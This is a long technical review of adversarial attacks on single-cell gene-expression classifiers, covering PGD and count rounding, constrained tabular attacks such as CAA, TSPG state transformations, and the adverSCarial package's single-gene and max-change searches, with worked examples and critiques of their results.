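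Karin and colleagues use the score to find rare cells. In one test, low scores helped identify immune cells that a signalling protein had stimulated. These cells made up between 1% and 10% of the training cells. A penalty on low scores would therefore steer an attack away from rare, real cells as well as impossible ones. The score also depends on how common each cell type is in the dataset, so Karin and colleagues compare scores only within a type.

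### Whether a PGD result survives rounding

A classifier usually receives processed values, so an attack on those values may have no counterpart in the raw data. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) calls the same difficulty in tabular data the "inverse feature-mapping" problem. Someone who changes a real object can't always predict how its features will change, and working backwards from altered features to a real object can be impossible.

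Whether a change must correspond to whole molecules depends on where it is made. Someone with write access to the processed matrix can enter 0.3 and the classifier will accept it, but changes to the raw count file must add or remove whole molecules to be believable. Measurement error and biology also act before normalisation, so a PGD result on processed values overstates how easily either could cause the same failure.

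Converting an altered profile to whole molecules can undo most of an attack's effect. For example, a linear classifier might use 2,000 genes, half with a weight of +0.05 and half with −0.05, and a cell might lose its label once its score falls by 10. The cell has 3,000 molecules, and 1,600 of its genes are silent, with equal numbers for each weight. PGD with an L-infinity budget of 0.1 lowers the score by 2,000 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 10 and changes the label. Conversion to whole molecules then returns all the silent genes to zero. The active genes contributed only 2 of the 10 points, so the cell gets its original label back.

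PGD produced an impossible profile in this example, but it revealed a real weakness that a different set of edits could exploit. Adding one molecule to each of 140 silent genes with negative weights also lowers the score by about 10, and the extra molecules amount to less than 5% of the cell's total. The larger total lowers the normalized values of the active genes, but the resulting score changes from genes with positive and negative weights roughly cancel.

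In other cases, no reasonable number of whole molecules has the same effect. A neural network may respond strangely to values between 0 and 1.47 if they were rare in its training cells. PGD can exploit that response, but no measurement of a 3,000-molecule cell could trigger it.

It takes little computation to test a particular PGD result by rounding the altered profile, normalising it again and checking whether the classifier still gives the changed label. If it doesn't, the test rules out that profile but doesn't show that the classifier is safe. Showing that requires an attack that searches among biologically possible profiles.

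### Building constraints into an attack

Research on tabular data has gone further with such searches than research on gene expression. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, NeurIPS 2024) defines four kinds of constraint: some features can't change, values have upper and lower limits, some features allow only whole numbers or fixed categories, and some depend on others. In its credit data, for example, a loan must run for 36 or 60 months, and an applicant can't have more open accounts than total accounts.

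PGD's projection step can also enforce simple limits on each feature, but relations between features need other methods. Constrained projected gradient descent (CPGD), which Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy took as their starting point, subtracts a penalty from the loss:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = Repair(Proj(*x*ₖ + *η* · ∇(*L* − *P*)))

Here *L* is the classifier's loss, *η* is the step size and *P* is the sum of the penalties for broken constraints. The penalty for the two loan rules is

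*P* = min(|term − 36|, |term − 60|) + max(0, open accounts − total accounts).

A record with a 40-month loan and five open accounts, but only four accounts in total, would have a penalty of 5: 4 for the loan term and 1 for the extra open account. A valid record has a penalty of zero. The attack follows the gradient towards both a wrong label and a low penalty. Repair then corrects violations of constraints that small steps can't satisfy exactly, such as a feature having to equal the sum of two others.

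Penalties work less well when the allowed values are far apart. For the silent gene in the 3,000-molecule cell, a penalty based on distance to the nearest allowed value would pull values below about 0.73 back towards 0 and higher values towards 1.47. An attack that takes small steps could stay near zero even if adding one molecule would change the label.

In Simonetto and colleagues' experiments, CPGD lowered accuracy by at most 4.9 percentage points across all 20 combinations of five kinds of neural network and four datasets. They set an L2 budget of 0.5 on the features and attacked only the records that matter most in each dataset, such as phishing addresses. They counted an attack as failed if the altered record broke a constraint.

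Their improved version, CAPGD, starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls. It also adds momentum, repairs the record at every iteration, and runs once from the original record and once from a random point within the budget. They compared it with MOEVA, an evolutionary search that doesn't use gradients. MOEVA keeps a population of altered records, changes and recombines them, and favours those that come closer to a wrong label while breaking fewer constraints. It works on any type of classifier but is slow.

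Simonetto and colleagues then combined the two methods into an attack called CAA, which runs CAPGD first and uses MOEVA only on the records CAPGD failed to change. The table shows each network's accuracy in per cent, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

| Data and network | Before the attack | CPGD | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses, TabTransformer | 93.6 | 91.9 | 10.9 | 18.2 | 8.9 |
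| Loan applications, RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Intensive-care survival, TabNet | 79.7 | 76.0 | 10.2 | 13.9 | 5.3 |
| Botnet traffic, TabNet | 96.1 | 96.1 | 96.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Botnet traffic, TabTransformer | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.3 |

CAA was the best attack or tied for best in 19 of the 20 combinations, though in two of them no attack had any effect. It ran up to five times faster than MOEVA alone.

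The botnet data matter most for gene expression because they have 360 constraints, compared with 14 for the phishing data. On the botnet data, the gradient attack CAPGD didn't lower the accuracy of any of the five networks, but the evolutionary search MOEVA reduced TabNet's accuracy to zero. With CAPGD alone, TabNet would have looked completely robust. Two more networks fell to zero when Simonetto and colleagues ran MOEVA for 1,000 iterations. A larger distance budget made little difference, so the main obstacle for the attacks was finding valid records.

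Impossible examples may still be useful for training. Simonetto and colleagues trained the same networks on examples from PGD and then attacked them with CAA. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.0% to 63.0% for RLN on loan applications, but only from 50.3% to 52.1% for VIME, another of the networks, on intensive-care survival. In some cases the training ruined the classifier, as when TabNet's accuracy on unaltered loan applications dropped from 67.4% to zero.

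### What a gene-expression version would need

Writing the count rules as penalties on processed values would require thousands of constraints, one for each gene, plus one for the total, which involves every gene. Simonetto and colleagues report that CAPGD becomes less effective as the number of constraints grows and as each constraint involves more features.

It would be simpler to edit the raw counts and run the usual processing inside the attack. The altered profile would then automatically consist of whole molecules and have a consistent total. Because log-normalisation is smooth, the attack can calculate gradients with respect to the counts and use them to choose which genes to change. It could add or remove one molecule at a time, checking the label after each change, with a limit on the total number of molecules changed.

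Such an attack would behave very differently from PGD. One extra molecule raises a silent gene by 1.47 in the 3,000-molecule cell, but it raises a gene with 50 molecules by only 0.02. The attack would therefore mostly change silent genes with large weights in the classifier. These edits would often be hard to distinguish from a few stray molecules in a real measurement. Poisson noise could set a limit for each gene, but the attack could still make an unlikely combination of small changes.

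An evolutionary search on raw counts could also test random forests and other classifiers without a useful gradient, but it would be slow. Fievet and colleagues found that most classifiers need more than ten seconds to label a group of cells on an ordinary computer, and an evolutionary search needs very many labels. The search would also still need a model of real cells to account for correlations between genes and for which cell states are possible, and that model would have the problems that Karin and colleagues' score illustrates.

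No attack of this kind on expression profiles appears to have been published. Fievet and colleagues change values in the expression matrix, but some of their changes are deliberately impossible because they simulate processing errors. Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi come closer to real data by moving the values of the genes that matter most to the classifier towards those of a real, misclassified sample. However, they work on values scaled between −1 and 1 and have no rule that returns the result to whole counts. Vashagh and Vashagh, whose attack leaves every profile intact, name only Fievet and colleagues' toolkit as an earlier attack on single-cell expression profiles. Work on constrained attacks has continued for other tabular data, for example in *CaFA* (2025), which deals with database constraints.

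The closest example in genomics concerns DNA sequences. Krishnan and Rangarajan used an evolutionary search to attack DNABERT-2, a pretrained DNA model, on recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA that help switch genes on. The search favoured letter changes that are common in evolution, avoided known short motifs and preserved the overall share of G and C. Two or three changes in a sequence of 300 letters were often enough, and between 20% and 50% of attacks succeeded, including those that made the model much less confident without changing its answer.

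### When the true label changes too

Krishnan and Rangarajan treat the altered sequence as keeping its true label, but call this "an assumption, not a proof". Even one changed letter could disable a real promoter, and a changed prediction would then be correct. Simonetto and colleagues (2023) also assume that a record keeps its true label as long as the change stays within the budget.

The problem is more serious for expression profiles because the genes a cell expresses largely define its type. If an attack silences a B cell's typical genes and activates those of a T cell, "T cell" is the correct answer. Plausibility constraints don't prevent this, because a complete and realistic T-cell profile satisfies all of them, including the requirement that the cell state exists. Evaluating an attack therefore requires separate evidence that the altered profile still belongs to the original type.

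Skovorodnikov and AlKhzaimi's use of misclassified samples suggests one way to get such evidence. An attack could move a malignant sample towards another malignant sample that the classifier has mistaken for healthy. Because both samples are malignant, a profile between them is more likely to be malignant than a profile between a malignant sample and a healthy one. This still isn't certain, since a mixture of two tumours may match neither.

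The Transcriptome State Perturbation Generator (TSPG) shows how hard it can be to tell an attack from a real change of state. *Cellular State Transformations using Generative Adversarial Networks* introduced TSPG, which pushes tissue profiles towards a chosen label, and *Cellular State Transformations Using Deep Learning for Precision Medicine Applications* (2020) applied it to a cancer patient. Each gene's values run from 0 to 1. The generator can change a value by up to 1 in either direction, and the program then clips the result to that range.

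Four terms in the generator's loss shape the change:

- one rewards a profile that the classifier assigns to the target tissue;
- one rewards a profile that a second network, the discriminator, can't tell from real data;
- one penalises a large L2 distance from the original profile;
- one penalises the distance from random profiles drawn around the target tissue's average.

On GTEx, which covers 53 types of tissue, the classifier assigned between 99.8% and 100% of the altered profiles to the target tissue. The tests used between 36 and 4,386 genes and targets such as lung, thyroid and heart. The 2020 paper takes these rates to confirm that such classifiers are vulnerable to attack. It also argues that the changes are biologically meaningful, and says its goal is meaningful transitions rather than fooling a network. The two claims can't both be true of the same profile, because if a brain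 sample's altered profile really has become that of heart tissue, the classifier has made no mistake.

Some of the evidence favours a real change of state. On a two-dimensional map, the altered profiles lay among real samples of the target tissue. When the target was heart tissue, the 20 genes that the generator raised most for each of the 53 starting tissues came from a pool of only 85 genes. Many of these are involved in heart and muscle function. The 20 genes it lowered most for each tissue came from a pool of 642 and were mostly related to the starting tissue.

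However, a successful attack could produce much of the same evidence. The last term in the loss pulls each profile towards the target's average, so the profile's place on the map is partly a result of the training. A classifier would probably also recognise heart tissue by its muscle genes, so raising those genes would be the easiest way to fool it. The loss gives only limited protection to correlations between genes. Its last term adds up the distances gene by gene, so on average it depends on each gene's mean and spread but not on how the genes vary together, and only the discriminator could detect a wrong combination of expression levels.

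The kidney-cancer case offers a better comparison because the patient, known as BP, had RNA data from both his tumour and his healthy kidney tissue. The generator made large changes when it moved the tumour profile towards normal, but far fewer when it started from the healthy sample. A real transition would require this difference, and a generator that added the same misleading pattern to every input would not have produced it.

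The 2020 paper also checked the genes that TSPG changed most against a standard statistical analysis of 236 tumours and 61 normal samples. The analysis confirmed 85.2% of the genes that TSPG identified as less active in BP's tumour, but only 34.3% of those it identified as more active. Results for five other patients showed a similar split. The paper attributes the weaker agreement to differences between individual tumours. Errors by the generator would also lower it, and laboratory tests of BP's preserved tumour tissue were planned but not yet done.

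The success rates reflect only the end of each transformation. Applying the generator's change in stages would show when the classifier's prediction switches. If it predicts "heart" after a tenth of the change, while the profile is still almost entirely that of brain tissue, it is wrong, but if it switches only once most of the heart's expression pattern is present, it is probably right. Determining where the tissue's identity changes would require an independent test, which should use different genes from the classifier's.

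Simulated data can be used to check an altered profile without relying on another classifier. *scCBGM* (2026), a method for editing single-cell profiles, uses synthetic cells built from separate contributions by cell type, tissue, batch and other factors. The simulation also keeps random noise separate, so it can change one factor and generate the profile the same cell would have had. A cell's profile after an attack could be compared with two known profiles, one with its original cell type and one with a different type.

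## Changing the label by editing one gene

A single-gene attack changes the expression of only one gene. It can reveal that a classifier depends heavily on one marker gene, a weakness that PGD misses under a small L-infinity budget.

Fievet and colleagues built this attack into adverSCarial, a free R package, and suggested that later versions could add FGSM and PGD. The manual for version 1.10.0 (Fievet and Hergalant, *adverSCarial, generate and analyze the vulnerability of scRNA-seq classifier to adversarial attacks*, 2026) describes neither, so comparing PGD with a single-gene attack requires other software for PGD.

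### Four datasets and five classifiers

Fievet and colleagues used four public single-cell datasets.

| Dataset | Cells | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| PBMC3k | 2,700 | blood of one healthy donor |
| AXILLA10k | 10,623 | breast cancer that had spread to an armpit lymph node, one patient |
| LIVER10k | 10,016 | breast cancer that had spread to the liver, one patient |
| KIDNEY10k | 10,790 | fetal kidney, six donors |

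Three of the four datasets come from a single person, so they can't be used to measure how differences between people affect a classifier. The cell-type labels for PBMC3k came from clustering the cells and checking each cluster for marker genes. The other datasets came with labels.

Fievet and colleagues used half of each dataset for training and the other half for the attacks. The five classifiers were scType, CHETAH, scAnnotatR, the random forest scRF and the neural network scMLP. They gave scAnnotatR only a short list of genes that best separate pairs of cell types. They trained scRF and scMLP on 100 cells of each type, and when a type had fewer, they created more by resampling its expression values.

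To attack a classifier, the user wraps it in a function that takes the expression matrix, the cluster labels and the name of a target cluster, and returns a cell type with a score. adverSCarial then edits the chosen gene in every cell of the target cluster and checks the cluster's new label. scType, for example, gives a cluster the most common type among its cells, so an edit succeeds only if it changes the type assigned to many of them.

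A single-gene attack can therefore overwrite a lot of data. Fievet and colleagues targeted 1,627 malignant cells in AXILLA10k, so each edit replaced 1,627 values, although the L0 distance for each profile was only 1.

### What the edit does to the gene

The modification type sets the gene's new value in the target cluster. Each type is meant to imitate a biological or technical event.

| Modification type | New value | Event it imitates |
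|---|---|---|
| perc1 | the gene's 1st percentile | the gene switches off |
| perc99 | the gene's 99th percentile | the gene switches on |
| decile+N, decile−N | the old value moved up or down by N tenths of the gene's distribution | a gradual rise or fall |
| random | a random number between the gene's minimum and maximum | natural variation or measurement error |
| positive or negative aberrant | an enormous positive or negative number | a processing error |
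| custom | whatever the user's own function returns | for example, dropout |

Fievet and Hergalant specify that the percentiles come from the whole dataset, not from the target cluster. Applying perc99 to a T-cell gene in a cluster of B cells can therefore give the B cells an expression level normal only in T cells. For aberrant values, the manual uses plus or minus 10,000 times the gene's own maximum, whereas the paper uses a multiple of the whole dataset's maximum. Under the manual's rule, a gene whose highest log-normalised value is 4 would be set to 40,000 or −40,000.

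### Searching 20,000 genes

A dataset has about 20,000 genes. At 10 seconds per classification, testing them one at a time would take 20,000 × 10 = 200,000 seconds, or about 55 hours, for one cluster and one modification type. adverSCarial saves time by editing many genes at once:

1. Divide the genes into 100 bins of 200.
2. Edit every gene in a bin at the same time and classify the cluster.
3. If the label stays the same, drop the bin. If it changes, split the bin in half and test each half.
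4. Keep halving the groups that change the label until a group contains one gene.

Fievet and colleagues estimate that finding one attack takes 100 + log₂(20,000) ≈ 114 runs, which take less than 20 minutes. Counting the steps gives 116, because narrowing a bin of 200 genes to a single gene takes eight rounds of halving with two tests each, which adds 16 runs to the 100.

Their actual running times were often longer. On a laptop with 8 GB of memory, a perc1 search on scType took 4 minutes for 72 natural killer cells in PBMC3k and found nothing. A search for the 1,627 malignant cells in AXILLA10k took 2 hours and also found nothing. A search for 1,325 kidney epithelial cells took 4 hours and found two genes.

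The saving also disappears when most genes can change the label. Reaching every gene in a bin of 137 takes 273 runs, about two per gene, so testing the genes individually would be faster for a classifier that almost any edit can fool.

The method can miss genes because edits in the same bin can cancel out. Suppose a cluster has a score of 2 for "B cell" and loses that label if the score falls below zero. One bin contains gene A, which lowers the score by 3 when switched on, and gene B, which raises it by 3. Another bin contains genes C, D, E and F, each of which lowers the score by 0.6. The other genes in both bins have no effect.

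| Genes switched on | Score | Is the label still "B cell"? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.0 | yes |
| A | −1.0 | no |
| C, D, E and F | −0.4 | no |
| C and D | 0.8 | yes |
| E and F | 0.8 | yes |

The search drops the first bin, so it misses gene A, which is enough on its own to change the label. The second bin contains a four-gene attack but no single-gene attack. Editing the whole bin changes the label, but if C and D fall in one half and E and F in the other, editing either half alone does not, and the search ends without a result.

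Fievet and Hergalant start with 100 bins because edits in a larger group are more likely to cancel each other out. Smaller bins reduce this problem but don't remove it. With scType, some cancellation is likely because perc99 switches on any positive and negative markers in a bin. Cancellation can hide attacks, but the last step tests each gene alone, so every attack the search finds is real and the total is a minimum. Shuffling the genes into new bins and searching again would probably find more.

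Two settings affect what the total means. By default, any change of label is a success, including a change to no label, which may be the right response to a strange profile. The user can restrict the search to changes from one cell type to another. The second setting is a faster overview mode, which starts with 20 bins and stops at groups of 100 genes. Its totals give a rough idea of where a classifier is weak, but they don't count single genes.

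If editing one gene doesn't change the label, editing two might. adverSCarial has a grid search that tries every combination of edits on a short list of genes, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the length of the list. If each of ten genes can be left alone, switched off or switched on, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, which would take about a week to run at 10 seconds each. A faster option tries random combinations until the label changes, then drops as many genes from the combination as it can while keeping the label changed.

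### Attacks found on PBMC3k

Fievet and colleagues first attacked scType on all of PBMC3k. Switching a gene off rarely changed the label; it worked for an average of one gene per cell type and a maximum of five. Switching a gene on worked for 11.9 genes on average, ranging from none for platelets to 40 for the most vulnerable type. Setting a gene to a positive aberrant value worked for 151 genes on average, and setting it to a negative one worked for 30.8.

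They then compared all five classifiers on the test half of PBMC3k, which has nine cell types. The table shows the total number of successful attacks across those types.

| Classifier | perc1 and perc99 | decile+5 | Positive and negative aberrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| scType | 185 | 7 | more than 1,500 |
| CHETAH | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| scAnnotatR | 6 | 0 | 80 |
| scMLP | 0 | 0 | about 200,000 |
| scRF | 0 | 0 | 0 |

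Which classifier is most vulnerable depends on the type of edit. The neural network is by far the most vulnerable if aberrant values are allowed, but no edit within a gene's normal expression range changed the network's label. scType was the most vulnerable to edits within that range.

Calculating success rates from these totals requires the number of attempts. Each success is a combination of a gene, a cell type and a modification type, so the total of 200,000 for scMLP can far exceed the number of genes in PBMC3k. The random forest considered 117 genes at each branching point, the square root of the total, which implies that PBMC3k had about 13,700 genes after processing. With nine cell types and two modification types, the percentile and aberrant columns each cover about 13,700 × 9 × 2 = 246,600 possible edits. The 185 successful attacks on scType are then 0.08% of the possible edits,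 and the 200,000 on scMLP are 81%.

Research on text classifiers has worked out better measures for this kind of attack. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, replaced one word in a sentence to change the predicted category, and distinguished three quantities:

- the attack success rate is the share of sentences for which the attack finds at least one working change;
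- the flip capability of a word is the share of correctly classified sentences whose label that word can change;
- robustness is the share of all sentence-word pairs for which no such change works, which equals one minus the average flip capability.

For gene expression, clusters correspond to sentences and gene edits to words. Suppose two classifiers are each tested on nine clusters, and nine attacks succeed against each classifier. If all nine attacks on the first classifier affect the same cluster, its attack success rate is 11%. If the second has one successful attack for each cluster, its rate is 100%, although the two classifiers have the same total and the same robustness. Xu and colleagues found a working single-word change for 93.5% of movie reviews with one widely used type of language model. The PBMC3k totals can't be converted into such a rate without the breakdown by cell type.

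The success rate also depends on which edits are counted. scAnnotatR ignores every gene outside its short list, so most of the 246,600 edits could not have affected it. If the list had 100 genes, only 1,800 edits could matter, and the 80 aberrant attacks would be 4.4% of those, compared with 0.03% of all edits. The rate over all genes is relevant to errors that could hit any gene, but if a tamperer knows which genes the classifier uses, the rate over those genes is more relevant.

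Neither rate is the probability that a real error will change a label, because real errors don't choose genes and values evenly.

### Why outliers fool the network and not the trees

scRF and CHETAH respond weakly to large changes. Fievet and colleagues attribute this to a plateau, because raising a value further has no effect once it has passed a tree's threshold.

The plateau explains why aberrant values did no more damage to the forest than perc99, but not why perc99 did none, since a switched-on gene often passes the threshold. Voting among the trees probably explains the rest. Each branching point chooses among 117 randomly drawn genes, so any one gene is likely to appear in a limited number of the 500 trees. If 350 trees vote "B cell" and 150 vote "T cell", and editing one gene reverses 60 of the "B cell" votes, the label is still "B cell" by 290 to 210, so an attack on scRF has to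 edit several genes together.

The plateau fits CHETAH less well, because CHETAH chooses branches by correlation rather than by comparing a single gene with a threshold. A rank correlation would give similar protection, because even an absurd value could only move a gene to first place. One outlier could distort a correlation based on the values themselves much more easily.

Fievet and colleagues attribute scMLP's sensitivity to outliers to the weights that multiply its inputs. If a gene has a weight of 0.001 in one of the network's units, a normal value of 4 adds 0.004 to that unit's sum, while an aberrant value of 40,000 adds 40, which can outweigh every other gene's contribution.

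The number of successful edits supports this account. If an aberrant value outweighs everything else in the profile, the network's output depends only on which gene was edited and the sign of the value, so a given edit produces the same label for every cluster. That label is correct for one of the nine clusters, so at most 8/9 of the edits, or about 219,000, could succeed. This is close to the 200,000 that Fievet and colleagues found.

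The aberrant attacks on scMLP therefore show that its input lacks a limit, but they show very little about which genes the network relies on. Fievet and colleagues recommend filtering out aberrant values before classification. Capping each value at the highest level in the training data would probably stop nearly all of these attacks, but it would not affect the 185 attacks on scType with percentile values.

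scType's own aberrant results have a similar pattern. Between 144 and 158 genes worked for every cell type, a much narrower range than the 0 to 40 for perc99. The likely reason is that these are mostly the same genes each time, the markers on scType's lists. If so, the total mainly reflects the length of the lists and not how weak a particular cell type is.

### Four genes that changed a label

Fievet and colleagues discuss four successful attacks in detail. For three of these attacks, they also tested whether the gene's expression differs between the original and the predicted cell type. The adjusted P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance, corrected for the number of genes tested.

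| Gene | Classifier | Original label | New label | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAM1 | scType | B cell | endothelial cell | none given |
| RPS27 | scAnnotatR | naive CD4 T cell | memory CD4 T cell | 1.69 × 10⁻⁵ |
| ACTB | CHETAH | memory CD4 T cell | naive CD4 T cell | 3.06 × 10⁻⁹ |
| CAMKK2 | scMLP | CD8 T cell | FCGR3A+ monocyte | 0.21 |

Fievet's tutorial, *adverSCarial, generate and analyze the vulnerability of scRNA-seq*, considers a single-gene attack a problem if biologists don't know the gene to be involved in that change of cell type. The tutorial's example shows that this criterion is too lenient. It attacks a cluster of dendritic cells in a small extract of PBMC3k, using a simple marker-based classifier, and excludes 14 well-known marker genes from the search. Switching on PF4 then changes the label to "platelet". PF4 is short for platelet factor 4, so its link to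 platelets is well known and the attack would not count as a problem. But the classifier is still wrong, because one platelet gene does not turn a dendritic cell into a platelet.

Switching on ICAM1 also changed scType's label for B cells, in this case to "endothelial cell", the type that lines blood vessels. Since scType only uses the genes on its lists, ICAM1 must be on one of them, either as a marker for endothelial cells or as one that counts against B cells. The association has a biological basis, because ICAM1 codes for an adhesion protein on the surface of endothelial cells. But activated B cells also produce this protein, and the attack left all the B cells' other genes unchanged, so scType's rule gives this one marker too much influence. Fievet and colleagues note that a single gene should not normally be enough to change the prediction of a marker-based classifier.

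RPS27 and ACTB differ between naive and memory CD4 T cells, so an ordinary statistical comparison would have found them too. RPS27 codes for part of the ribosome, which makes a cell's proteins, and ACTB codes for a structural protein found in nearly all cells. Neither gene is specific to either cell type. A low P-value also doesn't mean the difference is large, since a small but consistent one across hundreds of cells can be highly significant. scAnnotatR and CHETAH probably gave a real tendency in the data enough weight to determine the label by itself. The two cell types are also closely related, so the classifiers' scores for them may have been close before the attack.

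The attack on CAMKK2 probably reveals nothing about the gene's role in the network. CAMKK2 looks like the most interesting of the four genes because its expression does not differ significantly between CD8 T cells and FCGR3A+ monocytes, and Fievet and colleagues suggest that such genes could help show how a classifier works. However, they don't specify how they modified CAMKK2. They probably used an aberrant value, because no other modification type in the PBMC3k comparison produced a single-gene attack on scMLP, and almost any gene would have worked with an aberrant value.

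One check is to set CAMKK2 to a value that some real cell in the dataset has. If the label still changes, the network uses the gene to tell the two types apart. It would also help to retrain the network from a different random start and see whether the same gene changes the label again.

### Could a real cluster look like this?

Aberrant values are impossible in any cell. A log-normalised value of 40,000 would need more molecules than there are atoms in the universe, and a value of −40,000 would need a negative count. Such numbers can only come from a processing error or tampering, and a range check would catch them.

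Percentile values are more realistic because they come from the dataset itself, but for many genes the 99th percentile is not a high value. If fewer than 1% of cells express a gene, its 99th percentile is zero, so perc99 sets the gene to zero instead of raising it. In PBMC3k, this applies to any gene detected in fewer than about 27 of the 2,700 cells. The dataset includes only a few platelets, and if they make up less than 1% of the cells, perc99 can't use a gene that only platelets express to make another cluster look like platelets. The search would find no attack through that gene even if the classifier was very sensitive to it.

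Perc1 has the opposite problem. Most genes are silent in most cells, so their 1st percentile is zero, and setting a silent gene to zero changes nothing. Perc1 can only have an effect through genes that the target cluster already expresses, which helps explain why it found so few attacks. If more than 99% of cells express a gene, as may be true of RPS27, its 1st percentile is above zero, and perc1 reduces its expression without switching it off.

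Shifts by deciles are weak for the same reason. If 70% of cells have no RNA from a gene, every decile up to the seventh is zero, so moving a cell from the first decile to the sixth leaves the gene silent. This may partly explain why decile+5 found only seven attacks. Random values have the opposite effect because they are spread evenly between the gene's minimum and maximum. They make a normally silent gene active in almost every cell, at half its maximum on average, which rarely happens through natural variation.

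The percentile edits also give every cell in the cluster the same value, which would not happen in real measurements. Suppose the 72 natural killer cells in the test set all have an average of three molecules of a gene. Under a Poisson distribution, the chance of measuring exactly three in one cell is 22%, and the chance of measuring exactly three in all 72 is about 1 in 10⁴⁷. Even if every count were three, the values would differ after normalisation because the cells have different total counts.

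Removing the variation can make an attack look more effective than it would be in practice. Suppose a cell is labeled endothelial if its ICAM1 value is above 2, and perc99 sets the value to 2.5 in all 100 cells of a B-cell cluster. Every cell's label changes to endothelial, and so does the cluster's. If the cells had the same average but varied naturally, some would fall below 2. With enough dropout, most might have an ICAM1 value of 0, and the cluster would remain "B cell".

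It is also hard to think of an event that would change only one gene in only one cluster. A measurement error in a gene would usually affect every cluster. A biological change, such as B cell activation, can be limited to one cell type, but it would alter many related genes. Tampering is the closest match, because a person with write access to the matrix could make exactly this edit.

A more realistic version could start from the raw counts. For each cell in the target cluster, it would pick a random cell that naturally expresses the gene, use the gene's share of that cell's RNA to draw a whole number of molecules, and then normalise the data again. This would preserve the variation between cells and the link between the gene's count and each cell's total count, though not the correlations with other genes. adverSCarial's custom option accepts user-written functions, so much of this is already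 possible. None of the modification types in the PBMC3k comparison works this way, and it is unknown how many of the 185 attacks on scType would still succeed with this method.

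## Changing as many genes as possible without changing the label

The max-change attack in adverSCarial applies one type of modification, such as switching genes on, to as many genes as possible in every cell of a cluster without changing the label. This reverses the aim of a single-gene attack, which looks for the smallest edit that changes the label. If the classifier still returns "B cell" after the max-change attack has overwritten most of the profile, its decision may depend on very few genes.

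Let *S* be a set of genes, |*S*| the number of genes in it, and *x*ₛ the profile after the attack has modified every gene in *S*. The problem is to

maximise |*S*| subject to *f*(*x*ₛ) = *f*(*x*).

Fievet and colleagues call the genes left outside *S* the cluster's signature. Testing every possible set is infeasible because *n* genes form 2ⁿ sets, or about 10^4,124 for the roughly 13,700 genes in PBMC3k.

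### Searching by halves

adverSCarial's search starts by modifying all the genes. If the label changes, it splits them into two groups and tests each. In the package manual, Fievet and Hergalant describe three possible results for a group:

1. The label survives changes to the group alone, and also survives when the search adds the genes it has already accepted. The search accepts the group.
2. The label survives changes to the group alone but not the combined changes. The search splits the group and tries again.
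3. The label changes when the search modifies the group alone. The search splits the group here too.

The manual notes that the second result is common, because two edits can each be harmless and still change the label together.

Suppose a cluster has a score of 2 for "B cell" and keeps the label as long as the score is above zero. Switching on gene B lowers the score by 1.5, and switching on E or G lowers it by 0.8 each. The other five genes, A, C, D, F and H, have no effect.

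| Genes tested | Score when modified alone | Score with the accepted genes added | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to H | −1.1 | none accepted yet | split |
| A to D | 0.5 | none accepted yet | accept |
| E to H | 0.4 | −1.1 | split |
| E and F | 1.2 | −0.3 | split |
| E | 1.2 | −0.3 | reject |
| F | 2.0 | 0.5 | accept |
| G and H | 1.2 | −0.3 | split |
| G | 1.2 | −0.3 | reject |
| H | 2.0 | 0.5 | accept |

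After 16 classifications, the search has accepted six genes, leaving E and G as the signature. But seven genes can change without changing the label, because switching on every gene except B gives a score of 2 − 1.6 = 0.4. The search missed this larger set because it accepted B with the rest of the first half before testing E and G.

If the gene list had started with E to H, the search would have accepted that half first and later rejected only B. The same classifier and cluster can therefore have two signatures with no gene in common, depending on the order of the list. None of the three genes can change the label by itself. A gene belongs to a signature only in combination with the changes that the search has already accepted.

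A gene that the search rejects early might become acceptable once later edits have raised the score, but the manual describes no second attempt. The search therefore finds a large set that is not guaranteed to be the largest, and the true minimum signature may be shorter than the reported one. Running the search several times, with the genes in a different order each time, would show how much the result depends on the order.

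### What the maxSplitSize setting trades away

The maxSplitSize setting stops the search from splitting groups below a given size. The default is 1, so the search continues down to individual genes. In the example, if the search stopped at groups of four, it would reject genes E to H as a block, and the signature would double to four genes, two of which have no effect.

Fievet and colleagues used much larger values to save time. The table shows their example runs, with a maxSplitSize of 1,000 for the random forest scRF and 50 for CHETAH. They ran the two classifiers on different computers, so the times can be compared only within each classifier.

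| Classifier and edit | Cluster | Signature length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| scRF, decile+5 | memory CD4 T cells (blood) | 0 | 3 minutes |
| scRF, decile+5 | endothelial cells (lymph node) | 0 | 20 minutes |
| scRF, decile+5 | podocytes (fetal kidney) | 7,183 | 9 hours |
| scRF, decile+5 | malignant cells (liver) | 0 | 40 minutes |
| CHETAH, perc99 | memory CD4 T cells (blood) | 941 | 2 hours |
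| CHETAH, perc99 | endothelial cells (lymph node) | 546 | 2 hours |
| CHETAH, perc99 | podocytes (fetal kidney) | 448 | 16 hours |
| CHETAH, perc99 | malignant cells (liver) | 0 | 3 minutes |

A length of zero is quick to find because the first test, which modifies every gene, already leaves the label unchanged.

The 7,183-gene signature for podocytes probably consists of a few rejected blocks. Each branching point in the forest had 181 candidate genes, the square root of the total, so the kidney data contain about 32,800 genes. Halving that number six times gives blocks of about 513 genes, the first size below 1,000. Fourteen such blocks contain 7,182 genes, one fewer than the reported signature. Each block might contain hundreds of genes that affect the forest's classification, or only one, so continuing the search down to single genes could shrink the signature to a tiny fraction of its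 length.

### The signatures Fievet and colleagues found

With scType on all of PBMC3k, the naive B cells kept their label until only 9 genes were left unmodified. Fievet and colleagues describe these as the critical genes that define naive B cells for scType. They also state that the attack switched on 99.5% of all genes, but that would leave about 68 of the 13,700 genes unmodified, not 9. The two figures would agree if the search had covered only the 2,000 most variable genes, since 1,991 of 2,000 is 99.55%, but the main text doesn't confirm this.

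The same attack on B cells in the test half of PBMC3k left a signature of 27 genes. The standard annotation of PBMC3k has a single B-cell cluster, so the 9 and the 27 genes probably come from the same population, classifier and edit. Halving the number of cells changes the percentiles, and the search result depends on the order of the tests, so either could explain part of the difference. Fievet and colleagues recommend checking any new signature by repeating the attack and measuring how much the gene lists overlap.

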